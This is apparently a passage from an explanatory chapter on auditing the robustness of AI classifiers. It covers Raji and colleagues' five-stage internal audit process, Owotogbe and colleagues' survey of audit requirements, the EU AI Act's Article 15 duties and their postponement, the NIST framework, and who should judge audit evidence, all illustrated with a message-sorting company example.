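An auditor of version 2.1 would start with the claim, which still covers autocorrect mistakes. The company's test leaves these out, so the result supports only part of the claim.

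The auditor would also look at things that can't be learned from the score, such as whether the company set the 5-point limit before it saw the result, whether customers will receive the version it tested, and how often the developers had already used the same test messages. The auditor can check these in logs, monitoring records and dated documents.

Version 2.0 failed its test, so an auditor would conclude that the evidence did not support the claim. The failure would not show that typing errors caused a drop of more than 5 points, since the true drop could easily have been 4.

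### The five stages of an internal audit

A company's own staff can audit a system before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage process for doing this. The process is designed to check a system against ethical principles such as non-discrimination, and the paper treats technical reliability as related but separate. A power station, for example, can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Auditors can use the same stages for robustness if they check the system against a robustness claim instead.

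| Stage | Main material in the original process | Robustness material for the message company |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, intended uses, a review of who could be harmed | The claim, its exclusions and the harm from a missed urgent message |
| Mapping | People involved, a diagram of the system, records of past versions, interviews, a first list of possible failures | A diagram with the corrector, the classifier and any outside service; support staff's accounts of misread messages |
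| Artifact collection | A checklist of expected documents, including model cards and datasheets | The datasheet for the test messages, the robustness entry and the gate's logs |
| Testing | The auditors' own tests of the most important risks | Tests with autocorrect mistakes, which the team left out |
| Reflection | A final risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems and a summary report | A judgement on the claim, the fixes and the conditions for a retest |

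The auditors don't test anything in the first two stages, which should make it harder for them to choose the scope to suit the results.

The auditors list possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. They rank each failure by its likelihood and severity to decide what to test. The message company might list "the corrector turns a misspelled product name into an ordinary word, and the classifier misses an urgent message". This failure is likely and serious, so it would rank near the top.

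Raji and colleagues estimate likelihood partly from how often a failure occurs when auditors deliberately try to cause it. This could overstate the likelihood of robustness failures, because a system fails more often on inputs chosen to break it than on ordinary ones. The message company would get a better estimate from a random sample of its inbox.

In the collection stage, auditors may find that documents are missing or scattered across teams. They can ask the product team to write the missing ones, or write them themselves. This works for a system diagram, but a document written after the test can't prove that the company chose its limit beforehand.

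Raji and colleagues expect technical teams to ask what level of performance is acceptable, and note that ethical principles lack the agreed thresholds common in safety engineering. A robustness claim that includes an acceptance criterion avoids this problem, but auditors should still ask whether the criterion is strict enough for the harm involved.

The paper illustrates the process with two invented clients. One wants a smile detector for photo booths and might retrain the model on more varied faces after the audit. The other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and the audit might lead to the project being cancelled. Because neither audit took place, the examples can't show how long the process takes or whether companies act on the findings. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and think AI development needs to slow down for it.

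### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues set out to list what a robustness audit should include. They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar for studies from January 2019 to February 2026 and found 2,890 records. Two researchers screened the records independently, and 74 studies met the criteria for relevance and quality. The database searches required words such as "practitioner" or "developer" along with "interview" or "survey", so they may have missed technical studies of robustness that did not involve practitioners.

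The researchers derived 43 requirements in 16 categories from these studies. Sixteen requirements concern people and organisations, 22 concern the audit's activities and evidence, and 5 concern qualities such as cost and ease of use. The requirements specify what an audit should address but leave the method open. For example, one specifies that an audit should state which conditions it excludes but doesn't prescribe a particular test.

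In July and August 2026, 128 respondents rated all 43 requirements on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Forty-one requirements met the researchers' standard for "strongly supported", which was a median rating of at least 4 and agreement from at least 75% of respondents. The other two, about prioritising stakeholders by risk and about training methods that improve robustness, had 71.9% and 73.4% agreement.

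Workflow integration had the highest agreement of the 16 categories, at 86.2%. This is the share of favourable ratings across the category's three requirements (331 of 384), not the share of respondents who supported the whole category. The next highest category, on whether users can configure the testing tools, had 83.6%, and the lowest, on who should take part in an audit, had 76.4%. Because agreement was high in every category, the ranking is weak evidence that respondents considered integration more important than the rest.

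### Four requirements for integration

The final category has four requirements, because the researchers added one after the survey.

| Requirement | What the auditor checks | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in software development | The team tests robustness at the stages where it changes the requirements, data, code or model, and repeats the tests after important changes | 85.9% |
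| Checks in operating pipelines | The pipeline tests models before release, checks live data and has a set response to failures, such as blocking a release or restoring an older version | 84.4% |
| Compatible tools | The testing tools can connect to the system, read its data and run without unacceptable delays | 88.3% |
| Assurance of outside components | The audit lists the outside models, data, software and services, considers how a fault or change in each could affect the claim, and states what the auditors could not examine | Not rated |

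The message company's release gate would meet much of the first two requirements. An auditor could compare the gate's logs with the record of changes to see whether the tests ran for each one. The comparison would show, for example, if the company had tested each retrained classifier but skipped the test when someone edited the corrector's dictionary.

The requirement for compatible tools had the highest agreement of all 43 requirements, perhaps because a team can't use a tool that can't read its data. Many open-source robustness tools become inactive within a few years, so meeting this requirement once is not enough.

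The requirement on outside components came from the survey's written comments. Two respondents independently pointed out that the list did not cover models and services from other organisations. The researchers then went back to the 74 studies and found support for adding the requirement.

If the company replaced its classifier with a language model hosted by a provider, its auditor could measure how typing errors affect the answers, but probably couldn't inspect the training data or confirm that the provider hadn't changed the model. The audit report would therefore have to limit its conclusion to the model version and dates tested.

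Owotogbe and colleagues suggest using a software bill of materials, which lists the components a program depends on, and a similar list for AI that includes models and datasets. An auditor could see from these lists which models the system uses, but the company would still have to test what happens when one of them changes or stops responding.

### How much the survey can support

The researchers invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.3%) replied. They excluded 15 responses as inconsistent or apparently random. People who care about robustness audits were probably more likely to reply, which would raise agreement.

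Many respondents also had little experience. About 57% were aged 18 to 24. About 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only 42 of the 128 reported taking part in robustness auditing or assessment, although 73 had done robustness testing. The ratings therefore reflect what people with some knowledge of AI find reasonable more than what experienced auditors have found useful.

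The wording also made the requirements easy to agree with. Each was a statement about what an audit "should" do, and few people would object to checking data quality or documenting risks. Respondents did not have to choose between requirements or say what they would give up to meet them. They could agree that a company should test robustness after every important change even if their own company never did.

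After the survey, the researchers refined many requirements in response to the comments, so the ratings do not always apply to the final wording. The research received funding from Deloitte, which sells auditing services. The researchers say Deloitte had no role in the study's design, analysis or conclusions.

In the written comments, one respondent described integration with development and operating pipelines as "important but not foundational". Another doubted that a company needs a mature automated pipeline before anyone can audit its system. Two others said the depth of integration should depend on factors such as the system's complexity, its risk and the company's resources.

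These objections are convincing. Auditors judge evidence, and a careful test run by hand can provide good evidence. A small company that releases one model a year might do well with a written procedure and a dated log, but a company that retrains its model daily would struggle to test every version without automation. The researchers kept the requirements and took these comments as reasons to adapt integration to the system.

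Nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest giving the same system to several auditors, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing the evidence they request and the conclusions they reach. The study could also count the real weaknesses each auditor finds, which would measure the requirements' value better than how often the auditors agree.

### What the EU AI Act requires

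European law will make robustness evidence compulsory for some AI systems. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

Sorting ordinary customer messages is probably not a high-risk use. If the message company adapted its classifier to rank job applications, the new system would probably be high-risk, even if most of the code stayed the same.

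The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the main rules on robustness. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this resilience.

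The article covers attacks separately, under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data, tampered-with components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a recruitment system that learns only from the people it selected could keep repeating its early mistakes.

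None of this specifies how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable or which changes a provider should test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. According to the aai-institute guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, which connects engineering practices to the article, the Act also does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

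Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which for robustness include the metrics, the testing procedures, a description of the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested.

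The message company's robustness entry would already contain much of this material, with the metric, test data, result and date, but it lacks a signature. A recruitment system would need its own claim and tests, because tests on misspelled customer messages give little evidence of how well it ranks scanned CVs.

A company could also meet the documentation duty badly. Compliance items on Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page, for example, are yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. As with the yes-or-no questions in ALTAI, a company could answer "yes" after a weak test. The stakes are higher here because a large company that breaches the provider duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

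### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The EU passed this law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I.

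The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The core duties remain the same.

Legal 500's legal note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) explains that these duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage companies from improving older systems, including by making them more robust.

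The postponement is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. A robustness standard could therefore give companies much of the detail missing from Article 15.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would speed up the work, which they called an exceptional and temporary measure. A year later, they had published one harmonised standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

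In May 2025, the German standards body DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of *AI trustworthiness framework*, a planned European standard. Part 2 is now about transparency, according to StandICT.eu's page on the standard, and DIN lists robustness separately as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

The new project may reuse earlier drafts rather than start from nothing, but that date still leaves only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. A separate cybersecurity standard seems further along, since CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from May, had already gone to national members for comment. Companies may therefore get official guidance on attacks before guidance on ordinary disturbances such as poor light or typing errors.

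Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. A company can already write its claim, choose its tests and keep dated records. When a robustness standard is published, the company may have to change its metric or limit, but it would probably still need most of the test data and records.

### The voluntary NIST framework

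In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also covers reliability, safety, security and resilience, but it is voluntary, with no fines or deadline. The message company is therefore freer to match the amount of testing to the risk, but a company with a dangerous system can ignore the framework. A customer could make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

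Owotogbe and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework explains in practical detail how to audit robustness. Under either, someone still has to specify the robustness claim, collect the evidence and judge it.

### Who should judge the evidence

The developers of version 2.1 know the system best, but they want it to pass. Their manager may have promised it to customers by a certain date. Internal auditors from another department are further from these pressures but still share the company's interests. Raji and colleagues warn that internal auditors need to be aware of this bias to keep the audit from becoming an exercise in protecting the company's reputation.

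Independent evaluation also helps because developers gradually fit a system to their own tests and are likely to test for the failures they have already thought of. An auditor who uses new messages and checks for different failures can reduce both problems.

Outsiders usually have less access, however. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's parameters and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, training data, documents and internal test results.

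An auditor with only black-box access could add typing errors to new messages and measure the drop in accuracy. But they couldn't find out whether the company's own test messages were also in the training data, or when the company set its limit. Companies often refuse wider access to protect trade secrets.

External audits also tend to happen after release, when the system may already have caused harm. Raji and colleagues cite an external audit of facial analysis systems that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. An internal audit could have given the developers a chance to fix the problem before release.

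Survey respondents supported independent review a little less than most of the other requirements. About 76% agreed with it, 20% were neutral and 4% disagreed. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an audit state who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. Readers can then take a conflict of interest into account, although disclosing it doesn't remove it.

A company can combine the two kinds of audit. Raji and colleagues expect the documents from internal audits to help external auditors, who would otherwise see only the system's outputs. The message company's developers could keep running the gate after every change, while a colleague from another department could keep a set of messages hidden from them. Before a major release, that colleague would test the new version on those messages and check the records against the claim.

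This is probably enough for a tool that sorts messages for staff to read. For a version that ranks job applications, the company should also bring in an outside auditor before release and give that person the logs, the test data and the authority to run new tests.
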